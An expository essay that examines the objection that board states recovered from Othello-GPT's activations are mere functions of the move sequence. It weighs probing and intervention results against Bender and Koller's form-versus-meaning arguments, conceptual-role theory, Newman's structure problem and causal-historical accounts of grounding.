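# The objection that recovered world states are merely functions of the input sequence

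## How a move sequence fixes a board, and the objection built on it

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from the text before it. Researchers have found that the numbers inside such networks, and inside smaller ones trained only on the move lists of board games, can represent more than the symbols the networks were given. They can read off which squares hold black discs and which hold white from a network trained only on Othello moves, although the move lists never mention colour. Some of these researchers take this as a sign that learning to predict can lead a network from symbols toward what the symbols stand for.

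One objection is that a board recovered from a network is no better evidence of meaning than a count of the letters in the move sequence would be. The moves already determine where the discs lie, so a network that predicts moves well has to keep track of the discs, and doing so is only a roundabout way of modeling the moves. On this view, the recovered board is a function of the sequence, one more fact about it. The same reasoning would apply to a chess position, or to the contents of a room that a story describes. Whether the objection is a good one depends on what a few of its words mean, especially "determine" and "function", and a small worked example is the easiest way to show this.

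### Predicting the next move

A predictor network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and single moves in a game. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training runs the network over a huge number of sequences and compares its probabilities, at each point, with the token that actually followed. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so the penalty is large when that probability was low. The network learns only through an automatic procedure that slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

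Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied this recipe to Othello. Their network, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can put a disc (the other four of the board's 64 squares are full from the start). They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games whose moves were legal but otherwise random. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. The tokens start out as unrelated labels, so nothing in them indicates that C4 and B4 are neighbouring squares. Because the moves follow no strategy, the network predicts best by putting all its probability on legal moves, and which moves are legal depends on the board.

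### What two moves do to one disc

Two players play Othello with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns have letters and rows have numbers, counted from the upper left corner. The game opens with black discs on E4 and D5 and white discs on D4 and E5, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc so that it and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken line of opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal. The player then turns over all the enclosed discs, in every direction. A player must move if able and otherwise forfeits the turn. When neither player can move, the colour with more discs wins.

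Suppose Black opens with D3. The column now reads D3 black, D4 white, D5 black, so the disc on D4 turns black. White answers C3. The diagonal now reads C3 white, D4 black, E5 white, so D4 turns white again. The transcript so far is "D3, C3". It doesn't mention colours or D4, and Othello-GPT's vocabulary has no token for D4, because players never place a disc there. Yet anyone who knows the rules can work out from these two moves that D4 holds a white disc. If White had played either of its other legal replies, E3 or C5, D4 would have stayed black.

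If Black continues with C4, the white disc on D4 lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black again. Playing the same moves in another order (Black C4, White C3, Black D3) also changes D4's colour three times and gives the same final position. The rules therefore map two different transcripts to one board.

Outside the centre, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the transcript. Li and colleagues note that this is a linear function of the input, a weighted sum of yes-or-no entries for the tokens. A disc's colour is harder to determine because it depends on who placed the disc and on every later move that turned it. The transcript does not record who made each move. The players usually alternate, but a forfeited turn breaks the pattern, and one can tell when that happens only from the position. Li and colleagues call the full black, white or empty state a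 generally nonlinear function of the tokens, though one that a short program can easily compute.

### Activations, probes and interventions

As a network processes a transcript, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each computes 512 activations per move. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, the activations change with the input.

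A probe is a second, much smaller system trained to read a chosen fact from the activations. To build one for a given square, an experimenter runs the network on many partial games, records the activations, labels each record with what the square held at that moment, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the record. The experimenter then tests the classifier on new games. A linear probe can use only weighted sums of the activations. Li and colleagues also used probes with one hidden layer, which can perform more complex computations. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) points out that the activations might hold nothing except a compressed copy of the moves, and that a strong enough probe could work out the board from that copy by itself. The probe's success would then be due to its own computation rather than the network's.

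An intervention addresses a different worry, that the network might encode a readable board without using it. The experimenter picks one disc and alters the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that disc changes to the opposite colour. The network then finishes its computation from the altered activations. Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at successive layers, because later layers also use information that the edit has not changed. If the predicted moves change to those legal on the altered board, the represented state contributed to the prediction.

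Kenneth Li presents this as a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves but never sees the board. After many games it begins to call out moves of its own, nearly all legal. One day the owner of the house finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current position. A prankster rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds represents the probe, and rearranging them represents the intervention. Li explicitly declines to say whether the crow understands what it hears.

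*From States to Dynamics* (2026) recounts how researchers have carried out both procedures on Othello and chess networks. To judge what a success would establish, it helps to separate three questions: whether the network encodes the state, whether it computes the state or merely passes along the moves for the probe to compute it, and whether the encoded state is about anything, in the way that a map is about a coast and can be wrong about it. A probe gives direct evidence on whether the state can be read from the network, and restricting the probe helps show whether the network or the probe computed it. A successful intervention also shows that the network uses what it encodes. None of this yet addresses whether the encoded state is about anything, which is the question that started the philosophical dispute.

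### The octopus on the cable

Two years before Othello-GPT, Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form (the observable side of language, such as marks on a page) cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between form and a communicative intent about something outside language. In their best-known argument, a thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which can see neither island and starts with no English, taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and poses as B. It manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refer to, so it repeats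 something B used to say in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus fails because this task requires connecting words with things. Bender and Koller conclude that it never learned meaning, and that more eavesdropping would not have helped.

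Suppose someone examined the octopus's brain and found a map of the two islands that changed correctly with every telegram. Proponents of the objection think the map would not matter if the telegrams themselves determine what it has to show.

### The objection in steps

Set out as an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The world state is a function of the input tokens.
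2. A good predictor of the next token must encode the value of that function.
3. Tokens and their order are form, so to encode a function of them is to model form.
4. Therefore, recovering the state from a network's activations shows nothing about meaning.

For Othello, the D3, C3 example is enough to establish premise 1. Premise 2 is stronger than it looks. It is supported by the fact that, once you know the position and whose turn it is, the earlier moves tell you nothing more about which moves are legal. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic, and Li's essay in The Gradient applies the term to the Othello board. But the "must" in premise 2 covers every predictor, and a predictor need not use a summary just because it is sufficient. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, mention a program that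 always gives the right tic-tac-toe position by looking up the move sequence in a table. They think it unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. Othello has far too many possible games for such a table, so a weaker "must" may still hold there, but it would depend on what networks of a realistic size can learn and not on logic alone.

Premise 3 reads almost like a definition. But the conclusion does not follow from it without a further assumption, usually unstated, that nothing that models form can also be evidence of meaning. Someone could accept all three premises and reject this assumption, for instance by holding that computing certain functions of form is part of grasping meaning.

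The argument also combines two complaints, that the result was inevitable and that a board is the wrong kind of thing to find. The second could hold even if the first did not. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn the first into two tests. Roughly, they say a network contains a world model if some simple function recovers the state from its activations. They call the model "learned" only if no comparably simple function recovers the state directly from the input. A state can therefore be a function of the input and still count as learned, as long as that function is complicated enough. They call the model "emergent" only if no comparably simple function recovers the state from the output. This excludes unimpressive cases such as a network built to label the sentiment of a text, which will carry information about sentiment somewhere inside.

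The phrase "function of the input" can express four quite different claims, which need to be distinguished before later sections test the premises case by case.

### Four senses of "function of the input"

1. An activation is a function of the input tokens and the network's weights.
2. The input tokens, together with fixed rules, settle the target state.
3. The input tokens settle the target state only together with facts spread over the training corpus.
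4. Neither the input nor the corpus settles the target state.

Sense 1 holds for every network, trained or untrained, however well it performs. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in models that process text from left to right, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove something close to the converse: in standard models of this design, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, so the activations determine the prompt.

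Their proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between the resulting activations as a function of the weights. Because the network's operations are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They then show that no finite number of ordinary training steps will move randomly drawn weights into the thin set. Exceptions have to be built deliberately, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same starting vector.

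If the activations determine the moves, and the moves and the rules determine the board, then some decoder from activations to board exists for nearly every such network, including one with no training at all. The existence of such a decoder alone is therefore worthless as evidence, which is a good reason to keep probes simple. The theorem also makes it easier to say what copying the input means. The sequences D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 produce different activations but the same board. A copy of the input preserves the order of the moves even when it makes no difference to the board, so either the network or the probe has to apply the rules to get from the copy to the board.

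The board after D3 and C3 is a function of the input in sense 2. Freeborn (2026) says in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that the move tokens and the fixed rules of Othello determine a unique board at each step, but the network never receives the rules. Those rules include the starting position. Li and colleagues set up the four centre discs the other way round, so Black can open only with C5, D6, E3 or F4, and D3 produces no board because it is illegal. The moves also determine the board only if the players flip discs correctly. Under the United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules*, the right to correct a wrong flip lapses once the opponent has committed to the next move, so a physical board can differ from the one its transcript implies. When a text describes a room, the meanings of the words and the ordinary behaviour of boxes and keys take the place of the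 rules of the game.

Geography falls under sense 3. The word "Marseille" in a prompt does not contain the city's latitude, and no rule of English yields it. But many sentences in the training corpus, about ports, ferries, heat and trains from Lyon, together constrain it. Training on those sentences shaped the weights, and the activations are still a function of the input and the weights. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe that simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many such matters, from social structures to geography. Premise 1 is about the input tokens, so it covers Marseille only if "the input" is stretched to include the training corpus.

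In sense 4, the world state is not a function of the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which earlier researchers had found a single unit that tracked sentiment. They treat that unit as a model of the reviewer's state of mind. But a delighted customer and one paid to write the review can produce the same words, so any network could infer at most a probability for the reviewer's mood from the text.

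The same situation can arise in Othello. Suppose that the crow hears D3 and then a passing lorry drowns out White's reply. If White chooses at random among C3, E3 and C5, the disc on D4 is white with probability one third and black with probability two thirds, and studying past games cannot improve on those odds. Then Black calls C4. That move is legal only if White played C3, so the whole position is certain again. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a general result of this kind by Floris Takens. For systems that change by a smooth rule, a window of 2n + 1 successive observations is typically enough to reconstruct an n-dimensional state, even if each observation is a single number. Whether the input determines the state can therefore depend on how many observations have been made.

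## The case that recovered states are only form

Much of the objection's appeal comes from Bender and Koller, whose definitions are more exact than the octopus story suggests. They count marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, and the movements of a speaker's tongue and lips as form. Bender (2024), in *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, writes the relation they call meaning as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs in which someone could use the expression to convey the intent. Understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent from it in a particular context. Bender and Koller also recognise a standing meaning, the part that stays the same across uses. "It's cold in here" has the same standing meaning whether the speaker wants the window shut or is praising a wine cellar.

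Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, about the debate that followed the 2020 paper, notes that an intent can concern an abstract world as well as the physical one. So the definitions do not exclude an Othello board merely because the game is abstract.

M is like a table with expressions in the left column and intents in the right. A predictor trains only on the left column, and more text lengthens that column without adding anything to the other. Michael reports that Bender has called it a "category error" to credit such a system with understanding meaning, because form and meaning are different types of thing. Anything a network computes from the left column then looks like more of the left column, which leads a sceptic to the objection to Othello-GPT. However, the objection depends heavily on how understanding is defined. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language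 Models* (2025) draws on a philosophical tradition in which understanding a concept mainly means mastering its connections to other concepts, as "bachelor" connects to "man" and "unmarried". Such connections could well appear in the left column.

### Java programs without their outputs

Bender and Koller's closest parallel to Othello is an imagined model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model is given only the code, with no compiler to turn it into something a machine can run and no record of what any program does with a given input. It is then asked to execute a program and give its output. They think the model must fail, because the text of programs does not include instructions for running them. Given a short program that sets x to 3, adds 4 and prints x, the model would have no basis for answering 7.

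Bender and Koller qualify this later in the paper. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer states what a function should return for a particular input. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer equips it to identify and interpret them, and they count such a learner as partly grounded. Michael doubts that it would need special equipment. If the text so far ends with "assertEquals(f(x),", the next token is usually the value of f(x), so a predictor has to evaluate the function to predict that token. He also cautions that programmers' choices of what to test may be systematically skewed, and a learner might be unable to separate their habits from the rules of Java.

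The Java example counts against the objection. If a program takes no input, its text and the rules of Java completely determine its output, just as the moves and the rules of Othello determine the board. Yet Bender and Koller treat that output as something form does not supply. Someone who says that the board is only form because the moves determine it should say the same of the program's output, and then the Java example no longer shows a gap between form and meaning. A defender could reply that an Othello transcript resembles code with unit tests, since each legal move reveals something about the board. That would mean Othello-GPT had partial grounding all along, so it would not be a counterexample to Bender and Koller, but the defender would have to give up the claim that the recovered board is only form.

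### No new information

No prominent critic seems to have published the objection as a worked-out argument, so any full defence of it is a reconstruction. The simplest defence is that a board adds no facts to the moves. A person who has the transcript and the rules can already answer every question about the position, and drawing the board only saves time. Information theory has a matching theorem that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The model's activations are calculated from the tokens, so a sceptic can say that if a list of moves has no connection to anything outside itself, then the activations have none either.

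The network started without the rules, though, and Freeborn credits it with learning a hidden model of both the rules and the board. A sceptic can answer that the network got the rules from other transcripts, which are also only form. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim, because the board is now a function of the moves and of rules that the network had to infer from a corpus, and inferring them is an achievement of some kind.

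This argument succeeds only if meaning is a kind of information that a text either contains or lacks. Geometry fits this assumption poorly. Euclid's axioms entail Pythagoras's theorem, so by this measure a student who can derive the theorem has no more information than one who has only memorised the axioms, yet most teachers would give them different marks. Bender and Koller's own definition does not fit the assumption very well either, since it makes meaning a relation between expressions and intents, which is not an amount of information.

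### Necessity

A sceptic can also argue that finding the board state in Othello-GPT's activations is unsurprising. Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient reports that the network's error rate in making legal moves is 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. A network can hardly do this without tracking the discs, so finding their positions in its activations only confirms that it predicts well.

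Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second. If every network this accurate must encode the board, the chance of finding a board is 1 whether the network grasps meaning or only models form, so finding one does not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

This argument works only if the encoding was inevitable, which is easier to say in hindsight. In the appendices to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early language model, some simple arithmetic. It answered wrongly or not at all, and they argued that such arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. But "three plus five equals" determines its answer just as the Othello moves D3 and C3 determine the colour of D4. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen put several of their prompts to GPT-3, the next model in the series, and that it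 got the arithmetic right. So in 2020, two leading sceptics did not think that learning to predict text automatically produces this kind of computation. A sceptic today can reply that sums are rare in web text, while every move in Othello depends on the board. That is fair, but it makes inevitability a matter of degree, to be settled case by case.

Even if a model could not predict accurately without encoding recoverable states, that would not be enough to support the objection. The probe would be redundant once the model's accuracy was known, but the accuracy could still be evidence of understanding. What prediction requires may also be part of understanding, as when a reader has to work out whom "she" refers to in order to guess the next word.

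### The interpreter's gloss

The hardest argument to answer is that the experimenter is the one who calls the pattern a board. The labels that a probe learns to predict, "black", "white" and "empty", come from the experimenter's knowledge of the game. Bender remarked in the discussion Michael documents that people who are competent in a language perceive meaning whenever they perceive its forms. People read meaning into text even when they know that simple rules produced it, which researchers call the ELIZA effect. A sceptic can say that people who know Othello read a board into activations in the same way.

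Suppose a factory has a panel of 64 lamps, each red, green or off, and 60 buttons that change the lamps exactly as moves change the discs in Othello. A log of the button presses could match a set of Othello transcripts symbol for symbol. A network trained on that log in the same way, from the same starting weights, would be identical to Othello-GPT. The same probe would recover the state of the lamps, and the same interventions would work. If nothing inside the network makes its states represent discs rather than lamps, then the board is an interpretation that people have added.

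The pattern itself need not depend on the observer. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recounts that linear probes did poorly with the labels "black" and "white" but reached 99.5% accuracy after Neel Nanda and collaborators changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", depending on who had moved last. The experimenters had to find labels that fitted the network. But labels for red and green lamps would fit just as well after the same change.

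Philosophers have proposed conditions under which an internal state represents something rather than merely correlating with it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, yet represents the streets. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A successful intervention on Othello-GPT is the kind of evidence needed to show that a state meets these conditions. But Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or merely features of text. The sceptic can therefore accept all four conditions and still say that the represented feature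 is a fact about move sequences.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and says that interventions strengthen the case that the network has a propositional attitude (a state such as a belief) whose content is the state of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue more generally that the activations of language models refer to things and can be true or false. Interventions alone cannot show whether a state is about discs or lamps. But Goldstein and Levinstein also consider theories on which a representation must emerge from a selective process such as evolution, and they argue that training qualifies. If history matters in this way, two identical networks could have states about different things because one trained on games and the other on lamps. Even then, Othello-GPT's games came from a simulator, so no physical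 disc played any part. The gloss argument succeeds only if the origin of the data makes no difference to what a state is about. Philosophers of mind dispute this, and looking inside a network will not settle it.

### Who holds the view

Neither Bender nor Koller seems to have commented on Othello-GPT in print. In the 2024 talk, Bender prefers the term "corpus model" to "language model" because such systems model how word forms are distributed in text. She treats it as obvious that these systems do not understand, since language consists of signs that pair form with meaning, and people use it in joint activity. Someone who thinks this would presumably not be persuaded by a recovered board, but the talk contains no argument about boards or about what an input determines.

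Mitchell doubts the quality of the world model, whereas the objection would apply even to a perfect one. Her early worry about powerful probes eased once linear probes worked, and she and some collaborators tried to disprove the result but failed. She still worries that the network may rely on a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules such as "if B4 has not appeared before A4, B4 is empty". She compares this with Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' motions using an unwieldy number of circles.

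The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sometimes uses wording close to the objection's. In *Muddles about Models*, a 2023 response to a claim that language models contain maps of space and time, he allowed that a chess-playing system may represent a game state but denied that it has a "semantic model" it can use flexibly. He guessed that ChatGPT could not reliably say how many white bishops were left after 37 moves. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), he called the Othello work the only solid result he had seen in favour of such models. He asks for a stable, accurate state that a system can put to new uses, which a better system could supply, whereas on the objection no recovered state would be enough.

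Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, makes the inference that the objection is meant to block. His letter *Does AI Understand the World* cites Othello-GPT as a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and he is comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent, though he considers this a question for philosophy. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

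### What a sceptic can grant, and what would count against the view

A sceptic can accept nearly everything that researchers have measured in Othello-GPT, including that it predicts legal moves, that the board can be read from its activations, and that editing those activations changes its predictions. Bender herself said in the 2020 discussion that the patterns in language hold a lot of information, and that a learner with a "toe hold" could combine it with those patterns "to get a long ways". She disagrees with the other side about whether form can provide the toe hold.

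The arguments for this view differ in how easily they can be tested. The no-information argument would fail for a network that encodes a state its input does not determine, such as the latitude of Marseille. If a sceptic counts the whole training corpus as input, nothing found inside a text-trained network could count against the argument, which becomes true by definition. The necessity argument would fail if two networks predicted equally well and only one encoded the state. The gloss argument is harder to test because every experiment on the network's internals gives the same result whether the pattern is taken to represent lamps or discs. Connecting the network to a camera above a real board would tie the pattern to discs, but a sceptic would attribute that link to the camera.

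Bender and Koller's original claim is similarly hard to refute. Koller agreed in the same discussion that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a system that had learned only form. As Michael observes, this is a very weak claim. It requires only that the system fail some test, so no number of passed tests can refute it. The Java example is more definite because it specifies the test. One could train a predictor on a large body of code with the unit tests and any printed results removed, then ask it for the outputs of programs it has never seen. If it answers correctly, form was enough to teach it at least one thing that Bender and Koller counted as meaning.

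## The case that recovered states are a step toward meaning

People resist the objection for two reasons. Some think that meaning consists in structure, or in how concepts relate to one another, so a system that tracks states already has part of it. Others agree with the sceptic that internal structure alone never makes a state about anything, but think that the causes behind a text and the history of a network's training can. Both camps disagree with Bender and Koller, but they also disagree substantially with each other.

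### Meaning as shared structure

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard made a case for structure in *Minds and Machines* in 2023. He thinks it is probably possible to learn what words refer to from text alone, though he observed that even the fiercest critics of the octopus argument had granted that it is not.

He starts from the fact that people everywhere talk about roughly the same world. The same concepts should therefore tend to occur together in English and in Spanish, and in text and in photographs. Machine translation gives this some support. When one network is trained only on English and another only on Spanish, with no translated sentences, each turns every word into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The two sets of points often have nearly the same shape, so rotating one onto the other should place "dog" close to "perro".

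Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from English text and, separately, from a very large set of photographs without captions. They think it could not count the jumping dogs in a new picture. Søgaard answers that if the model's vectors for words and its vectors for pictures form the same shape, it could align the two and find the dogs. He has experimental evidence that this works when the system gets some help matching words to pictures, and he expects it to work eventually without help. He also finds a small gap in their octopus thought experiment, because the octopus lives through the same weather as the islanders and could notice that one word turns up mostly during storms.

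Søgaard can accept premises 1 and 2 of the objection, but he has to reject premise 3 in the sense the objection requires, which is that a system that models form models nothing else. If language and the world share enough structure, a system that models one also models much of the other. However, his claim covers only the standing meaning of words, not what a particular speaker intends by them, which is Bender and Koller's main concern.

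*A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) makes two relevant objections to Søgaard's proposal. First, the methods for aligning the two spaces introduce "semantic contamination". For example, someone who starts the process with pictures already paired with words has supplied the reference. Second, even a perfect match of shape is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. It clearly isn't necessary, since the name "Paris" does not resemble Paris. Showing that it isn't sufficient is harder, and the result is a problem for much more than Søgaard's proposal.

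### Meaning as conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Felix Hill, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reference is the wrong requirement for meaning. They favour a conceptual-role theory, on which the meaning of a concept depends on its relations to other concepts, such as what follows from it and what it rules out. The word "and" is the easiest case. Someone who knows that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that each of them follows from "A and B", seems to know all there is to know about what "and" means, without anyone having to point at anything. Piantadosi and Hill think much of the rest of the vocabulary works similarly, and that a language model can acquire such roles in the relations among its internal states.

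On this theory, "white disc on D4" means what it does in Othello because of its consequences: nobody can place another disc there, Black can turn the disc over by enclosing it, and after the moves D3 and C3 it makes C4 a legal move. If an experimenter edits one state in Othello-GPT and the predictions change in these ways, the state has at least part of that role. A conceptual-role theorist can therefore accept all three premises but deny the conclusion by rejecting the unstated assumption that something that models form cannot be evidence of meaning.

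The theory also has a quick answer to the factory with its panel of lamps. A network trained on the log of button presses has states with the same roles as Othello-GPT's, so under the theory the two networks mean the same thing, and the difference between discs and lamps is irrelevant. Some people will find that liberating, and others will take it as proof that the theory has changed the subject. It certainly uses "meaning" in a different sense from Bender and Koller, who define it as a relation between an expression and an intent about something outside language. By contrast, a conceptual role can exist without anything outside language.

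The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the standard reason for dissatisfaction in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could go from characters to more characters forever, on what he called a "merry-go-round", without finding out which ones stand for horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) build their account on this worry in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They concede that inferential roles may be enough for words like "and", but they point out that such words don't name anything in the world, so the concession covers a small and unusual part of language.

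### Tracking states as a grade of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz assume that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and they distinguish three grades of understanding. A network has conceptual understanding when one internal feature covers many descriptions of a thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects features into facts, which may be fixed ("Marie Curie was a physicist") or may change from moment to moment. Principled understanding requires finding a rule that unifies many facts. Othello-GPT is their example of a network that tracks changing facts.

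Beckmann and Queloz also consider an objection similar to premise 2. A sceptic might say that any system that predicts well has to compress its data, and that efficient compression requires internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. Finding such a variable would then be no evidence that it represents anything. They reply that one should look at how the system uses the variable. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When they set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature clearly affects what the model writes. The answer is also false, which matters because many philosophers hold that it must be possible to apply a concept wrongly.

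The problem is sharper for a climate model. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in its numbers even if no variable stands for a jet stream, but nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz think Othello-GPT differs because its board is unusually easy to read. Weighted sums of the network's activations recover the "mine", "yours" and "empty" labels almost perfectly.

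Each square has its own directions in the space of activations, and when Beckmann and Queloz flattened these directions onto a plane, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other in rough rows and columns. This arrangement was not necessary, since an ordinary program could store the squares anywhere in memory and work out the neighbours by a rule. Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about the result because Li and colleagues had found a fainter, more jumbled grid even with probes trained on random projections of the moves, which suggests that the probing method produces some of the pattern. Nor has anyone shown that Othello-GPT uses the layout. The interventions on single discs are better evidence because they change the model's predictions.

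Like the conceptual-role theorists, Beckmann and Queloz reject the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. They also dispute premise 2, because they think a network keeps an accurate state only while that is the simplest way to predict. They cite signs that Othello-GPT relies on its board less in the last few moves, perhaps because simple shortcuts do well enough once few squares are left. If a network sometimes drops the state and still predicts well, it doesn't have to encode the state to be a good predictor.

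### Why a matching structure is too cheap

An internal pattern does not necessarily represent whatever it matches, though the grid of directions and Søgaard's clouds of points may suggest that it does. The mathematician Max Newman identified the problem in 1928, when he replied to Bertrand Russell's 1927 claim that all we know of the physical world is its structure. If so, Newman argued, we know almost nothing about it except how many things it contains.

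An Othello board illustrates his point. We can assign any 64 postboxes in a city to the squares of the board, one to each square and in any order, and call two postboxes "neighbours" if their squares touch. Under this relation, the postboxes have exactly the structure of the board. This always works because a relation in the logician's sense is just a set of pairs, and we can choose the pairs to fit. So to say that some relation among the postboxes matches the network's grid is to say only that there are at least 64 postboxes. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

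The natural repair is to forbid invented relations and allow only ones that exist anyway, such as physical distance or the way one disc's colour depends on another's. That gets rid of the postboxes. But it doesn't settle which thing each internal state stands for, because a structure can match itself in more than one way. Take the opening D3, C3, C4 and turn the board through half a circle:

| | Original game | After a half turn |
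|---|---|---|
| Black plays | D3 | E6 |
| White plays | C3 | F6 |
| Black plays | C4 | F5 |
| Disc that changes colour each time | D4 | E5 |

A half turn of the board puts black starting discs on black ones and white on white, so the relabelled game is as legal as the original and, if players choose legal moves at random, as probable. Relabelling every game in the training data this way leaves the statistics unchanged. An internal board that matches the real one square for square therefore matches it equally well when rotated. Reflecting the board in either long diagonal also works, which makes four perfect matches in all, so we cannot tell from structure whether a given state stands for D4 or for E5.

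Yet nobody seriously doubts which square "D3" names. Players settled that by counting columns and rows from one corner, and they have used the name the same way ever since. A historical fact outside the structure therefore breaks the tie.

Søgaard fairly replies that ordinary language is far less symmetrical than Othello. There may be only one good way to map English vocabulary onto the world, in which case there is no tie to break. But this reply doesn't resolve the factory lamp example. The relations among the lamps are as real as those among the discs, nobody invented them to produce a match, and they match the network's states exactly, so even a natural match can be with the wrong thing. *Can structural correspondences ground real‐world representational content in large language models?* takes a middle position. It sets out the requirements a correspondence must meet to help determine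 what a state represents, and treats it as a live empirical possibility that models trained only on text meet them.

### Causes and a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a network's states can have intrinsic meaning, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Researchers use "grounding" for links between a word and a sensory image, other words, the common ground between two speakers, or a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that all of these connect one representation with another, so none of them solves Harnad's merry-go-round problem. They are looking for referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises it, relations between words cannot give text-trained networks this connection by themselves, but direct contact with the world is not required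 either.

They take their two conditions from mainstream theories of how brain states represent. The state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. Some cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions. They fire when an edge is in view, and evolution kept them because responding to edges was useful. This history makes error possible. Smoke without fire is not an error, because smoke has no function. But certain drawings make people see a triangle where nobody has drawn one, and an edge cell that fires at the triangle's missing sides represents an edge that isn't there.

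Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a network trained only on text can carry information about the world, and they consider this the easy part of the problem. People who see and handle things write the text, so the world affects the network through them. Humans rely on such causal chains too, since most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute premise 3 here, because they deny that form and meaning are as separate as Bender and Koller suppose. For example, Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" puts the verbs in the order of the events. Across a large corpus, what people write depends at many points on how things are, so a system that models the patterns in the text picks up traces of their causes.

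The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen make a related point, repeated in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, that the strings in a corpus have "natural histories of referential use". For example, "D3" named a square before any network processed it.

### From predicting tokens to tracking a board

The condition about selection is harder to meet. During training, a text predictor succeeds when it gives a high probability to the right token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its proximate function, and they admit that it cannot make the network's states right or wrong about the world, because tokens alone determine whether the network has succeeded. For that, the network also needs what they call an ultimate function, a broader task that it carries out by predicting tokens. Similarly, a student who crams for a geography exam wants marks, but if the marks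 depend on knowing where the rivers go, the student ends up with beliefs about rivers.

Chatbots give proponents of this view their clearest case. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. In a simplified example, judges see pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. If an internal state helps the model say that the Rhône flows into the Mediterranean, training preserves that state because the statement is true, so the standard of success now includes a fact about the river.

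Othello-GPT had no such training, so its case depends on an argument that Coelho Mollo and Millière offer more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough. They find this most plausible in domains with strict formal rules, such as board games. A network may keep a record of the position because the record helps it predict the next move, and interventions indicate that it uses this record.

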